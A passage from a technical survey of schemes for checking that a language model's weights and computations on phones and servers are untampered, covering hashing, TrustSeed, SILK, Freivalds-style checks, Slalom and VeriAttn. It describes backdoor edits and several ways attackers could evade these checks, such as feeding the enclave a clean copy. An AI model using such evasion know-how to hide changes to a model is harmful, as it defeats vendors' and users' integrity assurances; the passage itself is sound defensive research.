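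Chen and colleagues consider three levels of trust in the operating system for DeepAttest. In the best case, the operating system can lock the memory pages so that nobody changes them. In a weaker case, it can't lock them but reports changes accurately. In the worst case, it is corrupted and the device has only a trusted clock. Because the clock also triggers checks, a corrupted operating system that hides changes reduces DeepAttest to periodic checks but doesn't disable it. The pages still go unverified between those checks, and the operating system could substitute other memory for the pages the enclave tries to read.

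The two versions of AttestLLM differ in what they assume about the operating system. In the first, Zhang and colleagues write that end users and resellers control the device and its REE, and they put only the TEE beyond the attacker's reach. They do not say that the operating system is trustworthy. They shuffle memory to hide the weights, and they check the inference program's path through its code to show that the attested model is the one running. In the revised version, they assume a trusted operating system that reports page changes.

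The revised assumption fits an attacker who can install apps and replace files on a locked phone but has not broken into the kernel, not one who controls the whole REE. Zhang and colleagues cite ASGARD as support, but in that paper Moon and colleagues assume that the adversary "fully controls the REE". They trust the main kernel only during early boot, before it hands control to the rest of the REE.

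Trusting the kernel also weakens the case for the enclave. An uncompromised kernel could check the vendor's signature on the model file and refuse to load anything else, without a watermark. The enclave would still keep the signature keys secret and repeat the test during use. If the kernel is compromised, however, it controls what the enclave can read. AttestLLM is most useful against attackers who can change the model in memory after it loads but cannot forge the kernel's reports, such as someone who has taken over the inference app.

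Moving the monitoring into the hypervisor would reduce this dependence. pKVM already controls which pages the main system can access. Since weights do not change during inference, it could make their pages read-only and treat any attempted write as tampering. However, a hypervisor manages memory addresses and has no information about which model or app uses them. Jain, Baig and colleagues, in *SoK*, call this the semantic gap, and observe that many tools for monitoring an untrusted operating system from outside have overcome it by trusting that system again. On a phone, pKVM would still need a reliable way to identify the pages the running model uses.

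### Adapters and weaknesses of the TEE

An adapter can change a model's behaviour without changing the weights that AttestLLM tests. It adds a small contribution to a layer's result, so the copied layer still passes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the threat and rely on checking the program's path and moving data around in memory to counter it. The path check should reveal code that does not belong in the inference program. It is less useful if the program supports adapters as a normal feature, because an unauthorised adapter may then follow the same path as an authorised one. The vendor would then have to authenticate adapters too, or disable them.

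All of these checks assume that the TEE is secure. Chen and colleagues concede that an attack on the TEE might compromise DeepAttest, and they mention side-channel attacks on Intel's SGX, which infer secrets from effects such as timing. Android cites pKVM's small size as an advantage, at about 10,000 lines of code compared with 20 million in the Linux kernel. But pKVM's security also depends on the firmware beneath it.

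The threat model also doesn't cover a reseller's physical access to the phone. Moon and colleagues describe pKVM enclaves as protected from hostile software in the REE but not from someone with physical access to the hardware. Tampering with the hardware of several hundred phones might cost more than the swap is worth, but if the whole product line shares one signature, breaking into a single phone could be enough.

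## Can every weight be checked without stopping the model?

Flipping one bit can ruin a language model. When Alsharkawy and colleagues, who designed TrustSeed, flipped a single well-chosen bit in GPT-2 Medium, the model's perplexity rose from 37.70 to more than 10⁴⁴. In RoBERTa, which they used to classify film reviews as positive or negative, three flips cut accuracy from 94% to 50%, no better than guessing. An attacker can cause such flips without write access to the model. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, a program accesses one row of memory cells so often that bits in a neighbouring row change.

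A check that samples a few layers per round, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues, may take a long time to reach a damaged layer, and it misses the damage if the signature bits are unchanged. A device can cover every weight by hashing the whole model, running all of it on a test input, or checking the weights each time the processor reads them.

### Hashes and hash trees

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short digest, which is 32 bytes long for SHA-256, the most common such function. Changing a single bit produces an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. If a model's digest matches the golden model's, the verifier can be confident that every bit is the same. The verifier has to store only 32 bytes for each authorised model. The hashing program can read the weights in small pieces, so it would fit even in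 TrustZone's 10–32 MB.

SHA-256 works through its input in order, mixing each 64-byte block with the result from the block before. Several processor cores therefore cannot share the work of hashing one long file. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing many pieces separately and then hashing the digests. Android uses one to protect its system software, and Android Open Source Project's *Implement dm-verity* describes how to build it:

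1. Split the data into 4 KB blocks and compute the SHA-256 digest of each.
2. Pack those digests into new 4 KB blocks, 128 to a block, and hash these in turn.
3. Repeat until a single digest, called the root, remains.

An 8 GB model has about 1.95 million blocks, and their digests take up 62.5 MB, less than 1% of the model's size. The device can keep them in ordinary storage because only the root needs protection. To check one block, the device hashes it and the three blocks of digests above it, 16 KB in total. Someone who altered a weight would also have to alter the digest of its block, then the digest above that, and so on up to the root, which they cannot change.

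### How long 8 GB takes

eBACS's *Measurements of NISTLWC hash candidates on one machine* (2026) covers a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer with four Arm Cortex-A76 cores, a design that phones have also used. On this core, eBACS measured SHA-256 at 2.03 cycles per byte. At 2.4 GHz, one core would therefore need

8 billion bytes × 2.03 cycles per byte ÷ 2.4 billion cycles per second ≈ 6.8 seconds

That speed depends on special hashing instructions in the processor. In an OpenSSL table that Zyngier posted to a Linux mailing list, the older Cortex-A57 takes 2.31 cycles per byte with these instructions and 11.6 without them.

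A Merkle tree speeds up hashing even on a single core. A single hash leaves part of the core idle while each step waits for the last, so many processors can hash two separate blocks in nearly the same time as one by alternating between their instructions. *lib/crypto* (Biggers, 2025), a set of changes to the Linux kernel, uses this method. For 4 KB blocks, Biggers measured 65% more throughput on the Cortex-A76 and 70% more on the faster Cortex-X1, but only 8% more on the small Cortex-A55.

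Combining these measurements gives the following estimates:

| Method | Estimated time to hash 8 GB |
|---|---|
| One Cortex-A76 core, one block at a time | 6.8 s |
| One core, two blocks at a time | 4.1 s |
| Four cores, two blocks at a time on each | 1.0 s |
| Limit set by reading memory at 57 GB per second | 0.14 s |

A phone can do much of the hashing while it reads the model from storage. Wu and colleagues' board took 3.27 seconds to read 8 GB from flash, and two cores could hash the data as fast as it arrived. Android's kernel likewise hashes each block of a large partition as it is read, because hashing the whole partition at boot would take too long and drain the battery, according to the Android Open Source Project. Reading a block is so slow that hashing it adds little time.

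### After the model has loaded

Hashing the weights at loading protects only the first read. According to the Linux kernel's documentation, dm-verity hashes each block when it is first read into the page cache, the copy that Linux keeps in memory. Later reads come from that copy, and dm-verity does not hash them again. A language model rereads its weights for every token, so thousands of unchecked reads may follow the first.

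The device could rehash the model periodically, which by a rough estimate would add less overhead than AttestLLM's sampling. The 8-bit Qwen3-4B takes up about 4 GB, which four Cortex-A76 cores could hash in about half a second. A board that generates three or four tokens per second takes about 30 seconds to generate 100, so pausing for a full hash every 100 tokens would add about 2% overhead, compared with AttestLLM's 6.9%.

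The estimate and the measurement are for different boards, so comparing them is inconclusive. A plausible reason for the difference is that AttestLLM runs each sampled layer on a batch of trigger tokens, using every weight many times, while a hash processes every byte once. The hash is also exact, so it would detect small changes that leave a watermark intact.

A hash changes when the weights are rearranged, and inference programs often rearrange them in memory to suit the processor. The vendor would need a reference digest for each arrangement, and a program update could change the arrangement. Like AttestLLM's sampling, periodic hashing misses altered weights that someone restores before each check, and a hostile kernel can still supply a clean copy for hashing.

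Hashing only some of the weights would be faster. HASHTAG, an earlier system, hashes those most vulnerable to bit flips. Alsharkawy and colleagues object that someone can fine-tune a model to add hidden behaviour without changing those weights.

### Hashing on the GPU

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moved the hashing to Nvidia GPUs, which run thousands of threads at once. Each thread hashes an 8 KB block of the model, and further threads combine the digests in pairs until one remains. The machine-learning library PyTorch scatters a model's layers around GPU memory, so Sentry uses a table of addresses to hash each layer in place. For GPT-2 XL, which took up 8.6 GB in the paper's tests, this method needed 54 MB of additional memory, while copying the layers into one continuous block first would have needed another 8.6 GB.

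The GPU hashed the models 11 to 269 times faster than the CPU, depending on the model and hash function. The CPU took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT-2 XL, which the largest speedup would reduce to about a tenth of a second. SHA-256 ran at most 30 times faster on the main GPU, because the CPU already had special instructions for it. The CPU baseline also hashed the file in sequence, so some of the speedup came from the tree structure, which a CPU could also use.

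The gain could not be as large on a phone, because the GPU shares the CPU's memory. At 57 GB per second, hashing 8 GB would take the GPU at least 0.14 seconds, compared with the one second estimated for four CPU cores. A greater difficulty is that a compromised driver in the phone's REE could return the expected digest, so the TEE would have to control the GPU while it hashed. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the user's verification software is secure, and they cover only tampering before the model reaches GPU memory.

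Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, give a security reason for hashing the weights on the GPU. On a server, the CPU may hash the weights and then send them to the GPU's separate memory, and an attacker could alter them on the way or after they arrive. Hashing them on the GPU checks the copy that the model will use. They present this as eliminating the gap between check and use, but they list tamper-proof verification among the features that need future Intel hardware. Hashing on the GPU shortens the gap, but an attacker could still alter the weights after the check unless something prevents writes to that memory.

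### TrustSeed: one run of the whole model

TrustSeed replaces the hash of the weights with a test of what they compute. Alsharkawy and colleagues designed it for an owner who places many devices elsewhere, such as chatbots that help customers in shops, and checks them from a server. Each check has five steps:

1. The server picks a random token and a random seed, and sends both to the device's TEE over an encrypted connection.
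2. The TEE uses the seed to select a small set of weights and changes each by a certain amount. The server makes the same changes to its golden model.
3. The device and the server each run their altered model once on the token.
4. The TEE hashes the output of the model's last hidden layer together with the probabilities for the next token. It signs the digest and sends it to the server, which compares it with its own.
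5. The TEE reverses its changes, and the device resumes normal use.

The seed prevents an attacker from using answers prepared in advance. The same model gives the same output for the same token, so an attacker with a clean copy could otherwise compute all the right answers beforehand. Those answers are wrong once the TEE has changed the weights, and only the TEE and the server know the seed.

The TEE adjusts a weight's existing value instead of overwriting it. Suppose an attacker has raised a weight from 0.3 to 0.5 and the TEE then increases it by 0.1. The device uses 0.6 and the server uses 0.4, so the tampering still shows.

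To decide how many weights to change, Alsharkawy and colleagues measured how many output bits differed afterwards. Unrelated outputs would differ in 50% of their bits. Changing 100 weights altered about 25% of the bits, and the share levelled off at about 30% with 700. They calculate that each bit then has 0.88 bits of entropy, where 1 would be completely unpredictable. They consider guessing infeasible because the last hidden layer has at least 512 values even in small models, and one wrong bit changes the digest.

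### Does it catch a single flipped bit?

The paper's summary describes TrustSeed as "reliably detecting even single-bit alterations". In the tests, TrustSeed caught every deliberate attack, including the damaging bit flips in GPT-2 Medium and RoBERTa, models trained on poisoned examples, and an edit to 2% of GPT-2 XL's weights that added a hidden trigger without reducing ordinary accuracy.

Random flips were harder to detect. Alsharkawy and colleagues flipped the most significant bit of randomly chosen weights in RoBERTa and GPT-2 Medium, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. They detected about 70% of single flips, and needed seven flips to reach 100% detection. The two results are compatible because an attacker picks the bits that disturb the model most, which are also the easiest to detect. But passing a check that misses about three in ten random flips does not show that the weights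 are unaltered.

The 100% at seven flips is what independent chances would produce. If each flip escapes with a probability of 0.3, all seven escape with a probability of

0.3⁷ ≈ 0.0002

or about one in 4,600. A thousand trials would probably include no such case.

The one-token input may explain some of the misses. A transformer's attention step uses query and key weights to determine how much each token should influence the next result. A single token gets all the influence whatever those weights are, so altering them doesn't change the output. The test also uses only its token's row of the embedding table. In Llama 3 8B, the query and key weights and the embedding table together make up about 1.2 billion weights, or 15% of the model.

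Repeating the check with new tokens would eventually reach other rows of the embedding table, but would never test the query and key weights. A short sequence of random tokens would test those weights and cover more rows per check. It should take little longer on a phone, because prefill reads the weights once for the whole sequence.

### Why TrustSeed is faster than hashing

Alsharkawy and colleagues compared TrustSeed with hashing the entire model by an existing method called PReFeR. They used two Nvidia Jetson boards, which are small computers with a built-in GPU, and a desktop machine:

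| Machine | Model | Full hashing time ÷ TrustSeed time |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | RoBERTa | 11 |
| Jetson Orin Nano | GPT-2 Medium | 7 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | RoBERTa | 11.6 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | GPT-2 XL | 30 |
| Desktop with RTX 3090 GPU | RoBERTa | 41 |
| Desktop with RTX 3090 GPU | GPT-2 XL | 127 |

The advantage is greatest on the desktop because its powerful GPU speeds up the test run. Both methods must read nearly all the weights once, so a hash that used the GPU equally well should come much closer in speed. Gan and Ghodsi's results with GPT-2 XL suggest that most of the 127-fold difference could disappear.

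On a phone, the advantage is probably nearer the low end of the range. Running one token through a 4 GB model takes at least 0.07 seconds at 57 GB per second, while hashing the model on four cores takes an estimated half a second, about seven times as long.

The device can't answer users while the TEE's changes are in place, since the altered model might produce nonsense. The pause lasts about as long as generating one token, plus the time to change and restore the weights. On a phone that generates 13.2 tokens per second, that is a little over 76 milliseconds. One check every 100 tokens would reduce throughput by slightly more than 1%. The TEE can restore the weights as soon as it has the digest, so the device doesn't have to wait for the server's result.

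If the TEE adds a small number to a weight and later subtracts it, rounding can leave a slightly different value, and these errors would build up over many checks. The TEE could avoid this by saving a copy of the 700 original weights and restoring them from it. The copy takes up less than 3 KB at four bytes per weight.

### Identical arithmetic on both sides

TrustSeed compares digests, so the server and the device have to produce exactly the same output, down to the last bit. Alsharkawy and colleagues describe a model's run as mathematically deterministic, but the result on real hardware also depends on the order of the additions. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic,

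(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

The first sum loses the 1 because a 32-bit number of that size can't represent a difference that small. A server GPU and a phone's NPU typically split a long sum differently, and a new driver may change the order. The digests would then differ even though nobody had altered the model. Hashing the weights avoids this because it uses only whole-number operations. Gan and Ghodsi confirmed that four types of GPU computed identical digests.

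A vendor could run the golden model in advance on a phone of the same type with the same software, and store the expected digests for many seeds. The server would also not have to run the model for each check. However, each seed could be used only once, and the vendor would have to compute new digests after every software update that changed the arithmetic.

### Changing a model that the TEE cannot hold

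The TEE can change 700 weights without holding the model if it can write to their addresses. TrustZone's secure world can write to them directly, but AttestLLM's pKVM enclave has only read access to the shared region.

The altered weights remain in memory that the operating system can read. An attacker could compare them with a saved copy, find the TEE's changes, and apply them to a clean model, which would then give the right answer. Alsharkawy and colleagues acknowledge this attack and rely on a timeout to expose it. Comparing two copies of a 4 GB model means reading 8 GB, which takes about 0.14 seconds at phone speeds. The whole response would take at least 0.21 seconds, compared with 0.07 seconds without the attack. A timer inside the device could detect that difference, but delays on a mobile network can easily be larger.

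The timeout also would not detect the substitution that defeats AttestLLM, in which the TEE tests a clean copy of the model while a different model in memory answers users.

### Encryption is not a check

Closing the gap between check and use requires checking the weights on every read. Ordinary processor cores are too slow for this. Four Cortex-A76 cores can hash about 7.8 GB per second, while decoding on a fast phone reads more than 50 GB per second. Hashing every read would therefore slow the model about sevenfold. Hardware designs instead place a small circuit between main memory and the accelerator.

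*TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) describes such a circuit for decrypting weights on their way to the NPU. To show why a vendor might want one, Naskar used a program with administrator rights to recover every weight of three small networks directly from memory on a Jetson AGX Xavier board. Tessera keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside the chip.

To decrypt 64 bytes, the circuit computes a secret string of bits, called a keystream, from a key and the memory address. It then flips each bit of the encrypted data wherever the keystream has a 1, an operation called exclusive-or. The address is available before the data arrives, so the circuit can compute the keystream during the wait. On three test machines, computing a keystream took 4–17 nanoseconds and a memory access took 39–72. From this, Naskar projects an overhead of 1.6%, but nobody has built the chip.

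This encryption keeps the weights secret but does not detect changes to them. Suppose a 4-bit weight is 0101, or 5, and is XORed with the keystream 1100, so memory holds 1001. An attacker without the key can flip the first bit to get 0001, which the circuit then decrypts to 1101, or −3 in two's complement.

An attacker who knows the original weights can combine them with the encrypted data to recover the keystream, then use it to write any weights they choose. If the vendor's model is public, Tessera would accept a complete replacement of the same size.

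Naskar calls the lack of integrity protection a "security-critical gap" and leaves fixing it to future work. The proposed remedy is to attach an authentication code to every 64 bytes and protect the codes with a Merkle tree. Full-length 16-byte codes would increase memory traffic by 25% and noticeably slow decoding.

### Fine or coarse authentication

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag computed from data and a secret key. Someone without the key can't compute a valid tag for altered data, so the device can store the tags in untrusted memory beside the weights. A plain hash would not work there, because an attacker could alter the weights and compute a new hash. The MAC should also cover the data's address and version. Otherwise an attacker could move a valid block and its tag to another address, or restore an old block with its old tag.

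The designer must choose how much data each tag covers. An 8-byte tag for every 256 bytes lets the accelerator check data almost as soon as it arrives, but adds 3.1% to the memory traffic. A 16-byte tag for every 8 KB adds only 0.2%, but the accelerator must buffer and check all 8 KB before it can start computing.

*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this trade-off by hiding small checks inside the weights. Flipping the lowest bit of a 4-bit weight changes the weight by a single step. Suppose the lowest bits of three particular weights must add up to an even number, but they add up to an odd one. Flipping any one of the three fixes this, so the vendor's software can flip the one that harms the model least.

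SILK applies 36 rules of this kind to every 512 weights. Each rule covers a secret selection of the lowest bits, and a keyed function determines whether their sum must be even or odd. With only 36 rules for 512 bits, the software can choose among a vast number of solutions. A blind change has about a one in 69 billion chance of passing all 36 rules.

The keyed function depends on the weights, so flipping a bit to satisfy the rules would also change the rules. Qi and colleagues solve this by separating the higher bits of each group of 512 weights from the lowest bits. The rules for a group depend on its higher bits and on all the earlier groups in the same 8 KB segment. The group's lowest bits enter the calculation only with the next group. A 16-byte tag at the end of each segment covers the whole segment, including the last group.

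### Computing before the check is complete

The circuit admits data in three stages:

- When a group passes its own rules, it waits in a buffer.
- When the next group passes too, the accelerator may compute with the first one.
- When the tag for the whole segment matches, the results may leave the chip.

An attacker who observes many checks can improve the odds against a single group by a factor of up to 512, so Qi and colleagues hold each group back until the next one passes. Altering a group also makes the rules for the next one unpredictable. The chance that altered weights enter the computation is then about one in a billion. This holds even if the attacker makes several attempts, because the circuit locks the key after 64 failures. If the final tag is wrong, the chip discards the results, so altered weights may briefly influence a calculation, but the output never reaches memory or the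 user.

SILK also protects data the model produces while running, such as the KV cache. An attacker who altered the cache could change an answer without touching any weights, and neither TrustSeed nor a hash of the weights would detect it. The software cannot optimise this data in advance, so the circuit uses spare codes where it can. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values, and some quantisation methods use only 255 of them. SILK uses the spare value as a second code for zero, so each zero can carry one bit of the check without changing its value. If there are too few zeros, the circuit alters the lowest bits in positions chosen to do little harm.

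### What SILK costs

Qi and colleagues embed the checks while quantising the model, so that the weights still to be quantised can compensate for each flipped bit. On TinyLlama, putting the check bits in fixed positions raised perplexity by 29.5%. Choosing the least harmful bits reduced the increase to 0.45%, and adjusting later weights reduced it to 0.07%. Across the 4-bit models tested, with up to 14 billion parameters, the average increase was below 0.4%.

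They measured speed by simulating the circuit design while it read all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The conventional guards in this table attach separate tags to blocks of 256 or 512 bytes, plus a longer tag for every 32 blocks:

| Guard | Extra traffic for 4-bit weights | Added time at 4 bytes per cycle | At 8 bytes | At 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SILK | 0.2% | 0.41% | 0.71% | 1.07% |
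| Conventional, 256-byte blocks | 1.76% | 1.95% | 2.24% | 2.74% |
| Conventional, 512-byte blocks | 0.88% | 1.19% | 1.50% | 2.01% |

At the lowest memory speed, SILK adds about a fifth as much time as the 256-byte guard and about a third as much as the 512-byte guard. But its logic takes up 28% more chip area than the 256-byte guard's. SILK also depends on weights being read in order, which is how language models mostly read them. Fetching 512 bytes from a random location took 5.3 times as long with SILK as with a simpler guard.

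These speeds are well below a phone's. At the 600 MHz clock that Qi and colleagues used to estimate area and power, four bytes per cycle is 2.4 GB per second, and 16 bytes per cycle is 9.6 GB per second. A phone that reads 57 GB per second would need several such circuits in parallel or a much faster one. Even the 16-byte speed assumes a faster cryptographic engine than they have shown to work at 600 MHz. SILK's percentages are good evidence that checking every read can add little overhead, but they don't predict the slowdown on a phone.

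A vendor would also need to have a chip maker build the circuit and to manage its keys. The security analysis assumes a separate key for each device, and each new key requires embedding the checks again, which takes about twice as long as ordinary quantisation. Sharing one key across a product line would avoid that work, but anyone who extracted it could forge weights for every phone in the line.

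SILK is useful against the reseller only if the accelerator rejects models without valid checks. The replacement model would then have to run on the CPU, whose memory reads bypass the circuit. Some buyers might not notice, because losing the NPU mainly delays the first word. Qi and colleagues also assume the accelerator itself can be trusted, so a wrong multiplication inside it would go undetected even if every weight arrived intact.

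## Can the enclave check the computation as well as the weights?

Checks on stored weights miss errors in the computation, such as an attacker skipping a layer or, as Cai and colleagues found, NPU code reading the wrong memory. If the enclave repeated every multiplication, it would effectively be running the whole model itself, so it needs a test that takes far less work than the computation.

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying a matrix of weights, W, by a vector of activations, x. In 1977, Rusins Freivalds published a fast randomized test for checking whether a matrix product is correct.

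### Freivalds' test

Suppose the accelerator returns a vector y and claims that y = Wx. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, computing Wx takes about 16.8 million multiplications. The enclave can check the claim in three steps:

1. Before the model runs, it picks a secret vector r of 4,096 random numbers and computes v = rW.
2. When the accelerator returns y, the enclave computes the dot products r·y and v·x.
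3. It accepts y if the two results are equal.

The two dot products take 8,192 multiplications, about 2,000 times fewer than the full product. A correct y always passes, because r·(Wx) and (rW)·x are equal.

For example, let W have the rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and let x = (5, 6). The correct answer is y = (16, 39). With r = (3, 2), v is (12, 11), and v·x and r·y both equal 126. If the accelerator returns (16, 40) instead, r·y is 128, so the enclave rejects it. But an attacker who knew r could return (18, 36), which also gives 126. The enclave therefore has to keep r and v secret.

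Without knowing r, the attacker has to guess. If y differs from the correct answer by an error d, y passes only if r·d = 0. At any position where d isn't zero, only one value of r makes r·d zero, whatever the other numbers in r are. If the enclave chose that value from a million possibilities, a wrong answer has at most a one in a million chance of passing. Repeating the test with a second secret vector reduces the chance to one in a trillion.

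*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) points out that computing v takes as much work as computing one product, so the test saves nothing if the enclave uses W only once. A language model uses the same weights for every token, so the enclave can compute v once and keep it. It needs the genuine weights to do so, and *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) explains that a commitment to them, such as a hash, is not enough by itself. The vendor could compute v on its own server, or the enclave could compute it during installation while checking the model's hash.

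From then on, the test uses v to check results against those weights. If the accelerator uses a modified matrix, its answer will almost certainly fail the test, even if a clean copy of the model is also in memory. The test therefore catches both altered weights and wrong arithmetic, and leaves no gap between checking the weights and using them.

### Exact arithmetic and reused secrets

The test needs exact arithmetic, because rounding could make the two dot products differ slightly even when the computation was done correctly. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), which introduced this approach for neural networks in TEEs, converts the weights and activations to whole numbers and calculates with remainders after division by the prime 16,777,213 (2²⁴ − 3). The true results must stay within the range of that prime, or two different answers could leave the same remainder. The conversion reduced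 accuracy by less than 0.5% on the image-recognition networks they tested.

It also has little effect on language models. Merbaum and colleagues used a 31-bit prime and found that perplexity changed by at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and 0.2% for Llama 4.

Slalom tests each layer with two secret vectors, whose entries come from about a million values. For a 50-layer network, Tramèr and Boneh calculate that the chance of accepting any incorrect run is less than one in 22 billion. They reuse the secrets and show that n checks raise the chance of error at most n-fold. Merbaum and colleagues object that reused secrets leak information over many checks, and designed a test with no secret state. The leak matters most if an attacker can keep submitting wrong answers and seeing which ones fail. If the enclave stops the model at the first failure, the attacker learns very little.

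### How Slalom divides the work

A neural network alternates between linear steps, which are matrix products or similar operations, and nonlinear steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Freivalds' test works only for linear steps. Fortunately, nonlinear steps take little work in image-recognition networks, about 1.5% of the computation for VGG16 on one processor thread. Slalom therefore has the GPU do the linear steps and the enclave do the rest:

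1. The GPU runs the network and gives the enclave the output of every linear step.
2. The enclave tests the first output against the user's input.
3. It performs the next nonlinear step itself, which gives the correct input for the next linear step.
4. It tests the GPU's next output against that input, and continues to the end.

The enclave derives each input itself, so the GPU cannot hide an early error by calculating correctly from the wrong values afterwards.

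Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom on a desktop computer with an Intel SGX enclave and an Nvidia TITAN XP GPU. Slalom increased VGG16's throughput by up to 20.3 times compared with running the whole network in the enclave on one thread. Part of the gain came from lower memory use, because the precomputed vectors reduced the enclave's data from 550 MB to 36 MB. MobileNet's throughput increased by only 3.6 times, or 6.4 times in a modified version, because it does few multiplications for each number the enclave has to check.

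Slalom reports that an unprotected GPU has at least 50 times the throughput of the enclave. Even Slalom's best result is therefore less than half as fast as inference without checks.

### Why attention is harder

In every layer of a language model, the attention step weighs the influence of earlier tokens using three vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. Several attention heads do this in parallel. Each head takes the dot product of the current query with every earlier key to get a score for each token. It then applies softmax, a nonlinear step that raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the resulting weights add up to one. The head then multiplies each value vector by its token's weight and adds up the results.

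The keys and values play the role of W here, but they come from the conversation and their number grows with every token, so the enclave can't prepare v before the conversation starts. *GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) addresses a similar problem in training, where the weights change at every step. Its enclave checks randomly chosen steps while the GPU carries on. Random checks suit a training run of many steps, but a user may act on a single answer that the enclave didn't check.

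Softmax also sits between two matrix products. If the work is divided as in Slalom, the GPU has to send the attention scores to the enclave and wait for the softmax results before it can combine the values. For a 6,000-token prompt, each head has about 18 million scores, counting only pairs in which one token can influence the other. Llama 3 8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so at two bytes per score, about 37 GB would have to move between the GPU and the enclave in each direction.

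### VeriAttn: letting the GPU finish first

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriAttn, which moves the softmax exponentials to the GPU too. The GPU can then compute the combined values directly from the scores. It returns the exponentials and the combined values, and the enclave tests both.

To test the exponentials, the enclave uses the fact that multiplying powers of e adds their exponents. It assigns a secret whole number aᵢ to each position and checks whether

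log(y₁^a₁ × y₂^a₂ × …) = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + …

Here, sᵢ is the correct score and yᵢ is the exponential that the GPU returned. Suppose the scores are 1 and 2 and the secret numbers are 3 and 5. Both sides should equal 3 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 13. If the GPU swaps the two exponentials, the left side becomes 3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 11, and the test fails.

The enclave can compute the right side without the individual scores. Each score comes from the dot product of the same query with a different key, so the enclave can add up the keys in the secret proportions and take one dot product of the query with that sum. It also computes one logarithm per row of scores instead of one exponential per score.

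To check the combined values, VeriAttn uses a version of Freivalds' test for floating-point numbers from *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017). The secret numbers come from a normal distribution, and the enclave accepts a small difference between the two sides. For one head with 128-number values and a 6,000-token prompt, the test takes about 20 million multiplications, compared with 2.3 billion for the full calculation.

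Chen, Zeng and colleagues set the tolerance at twice the largest difference they saw in honest runs, and run each test ten times. By their formula, an error the size of the tolerance would pass all ten tests about 2% of the time, and one ten times as large would pass about once in 100 billion attempts. Smaller errors usually pass, so VeriAttn shows only that the result is close to correct.

VeriAttn caught every error inserted into the GPU's results in 4,000 trials, and it rejected none of 4,000 runs with no inserted errors. Each corrupted number changed by at least 0.01, in a random direction. The trials did not include an attacker who tries to alter the answer with many small, chosen changes that stay within the tolerance.

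### Reducing the traffic and the waiting

VeriAttn ran on a server where data takes two steps to reach the GPU. The enclave first copies it from private to shared memory, and the GPU then fetches it over a cable-like link called PCIe at about 15 GB per second. While VeriAttn processes a prompt, it overlaps these transfers with computation:

1. The enclave copies the queries, keys and values for a few attention heads into shared memory.
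2. The GPU computes attention for those heads while the enclave copies the data for the next few.
3. The GPU returns the exponentials in blocks of rows. The enclave tests one block while the next is in transit and the GPU works on later ones.
4. When all the blocks for those heads have passed, the enclave tests the combined values and divides them by the totals.

Decoding has a different bottleneck. The KV cache may outgrow the GPU's memory, and sending the overflow to the GPU for every token is slow. VeriAttn's enclave keeps a complete copy of the cache and computes attention for some of the overflow while the GPU handles the rest of the cache. Adding the two partial results gives the same answer as one calculation over the whole cache. Sending about half of the overflow to the GPU usually worked best and was up to 1.7 times as fast as sending all of it.

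Chen, Zeng and colleagues tested four models of three to 14 billion parameters on a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX, a server TEE, with 16 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory and an Nvidia H20 GPU:

| Measure | Speedup over a Slalom-style division | Speedup over the whole model in the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token, 6,000-token prompt | 2.60–3.38× | 3.14–5.19× |
| Time per token, 10,000-token output | 3.86–5.42× | 2.21–3.15× |

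For the long outputs, the Slalom-style split was slower than running everything in the TEE, so moving work to a faster processor can slow inference when data has to keep passing between that processor and the TEE.

The decoding results depend on the researchers' decision to let the GPU cache only 2,000 tokens, although it had 96 GB of memory. In Llama 3 8B, the cache for 10,000 tokens takes about 1.3 GB. The limit is a reasonable stand-in for a server with many simultaneous users, but it probably overstates the benefit for one user. The researchers also did not compare VeriAttn with an unchecked GPU, so their speedups can't be converted into a latency overhead like AttestLLM's.

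### TensorCommitments: checking a sample afterwards

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi et al., 2026) describes a way to check a sample of the computation without a TEE. A server runs the model, and a client without a GPU verifies the run. The server first produces a commitment, a short value that prevents it from changing its intermediate results later. The client chooses which results to examine only after the server has committed. For each one, the server reveals the inputs and a proof that they match the commitment. The client then recomputes the result with its own copy of the weights, allowing for small rounding differences.

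Baser and colleagues measured these times on a server with an Nvidia A100 GPU:

| Model | Inference | Extra time for the server | Overhead | Time for the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 13B | 10.165 s | 98.6 ms | 0.97% | 12 ms |
| Qwen3 14B | 10.892 s | 101.4 ms | 0.93% | 14 ms |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 8.384 s | 32.9 ms | 0.39% | 11 ms |
| Gemma4 12B | 8.681 s | 51.9 ms | 0.60% | 12 ms |

The overhead is low partly because the client checks so little. Baser and colleagues state that their method does not prove the full inference correct. The method caught about 95–96% of the attacks in their main tests, and 90% of the cases in which a server passed off 4-bit computation as 16-bit.

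The client normally checks mostly the layers that affect the output most. If it always chose the same layers, an attacker who knew its rule could alter the others without being caught, although only about 4% of such changes affected the output in the tests. Choosing some layers at random gives every layer some chance of being checked, provided the client's limit on checking is high enough to include even the largest layer. The method also depends on a trusted setup, in which someone generates the public parameters from secret numbers. An attacker who obtained those numbers could forge proofs.

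On a phone, the TEE could copy the intermediate results into private memory before choosing which to check, so that they can't be changed afterward. It would not need the cryptographic commitment, which is useful mainly when the verifier is on another device.

### What would change on a phone?

Slalom was tested on a desktop, and VeriAttn and TensorCommitments were tested on servers. The following phone estimates assume Llama 3 8B with 8-bit weights.

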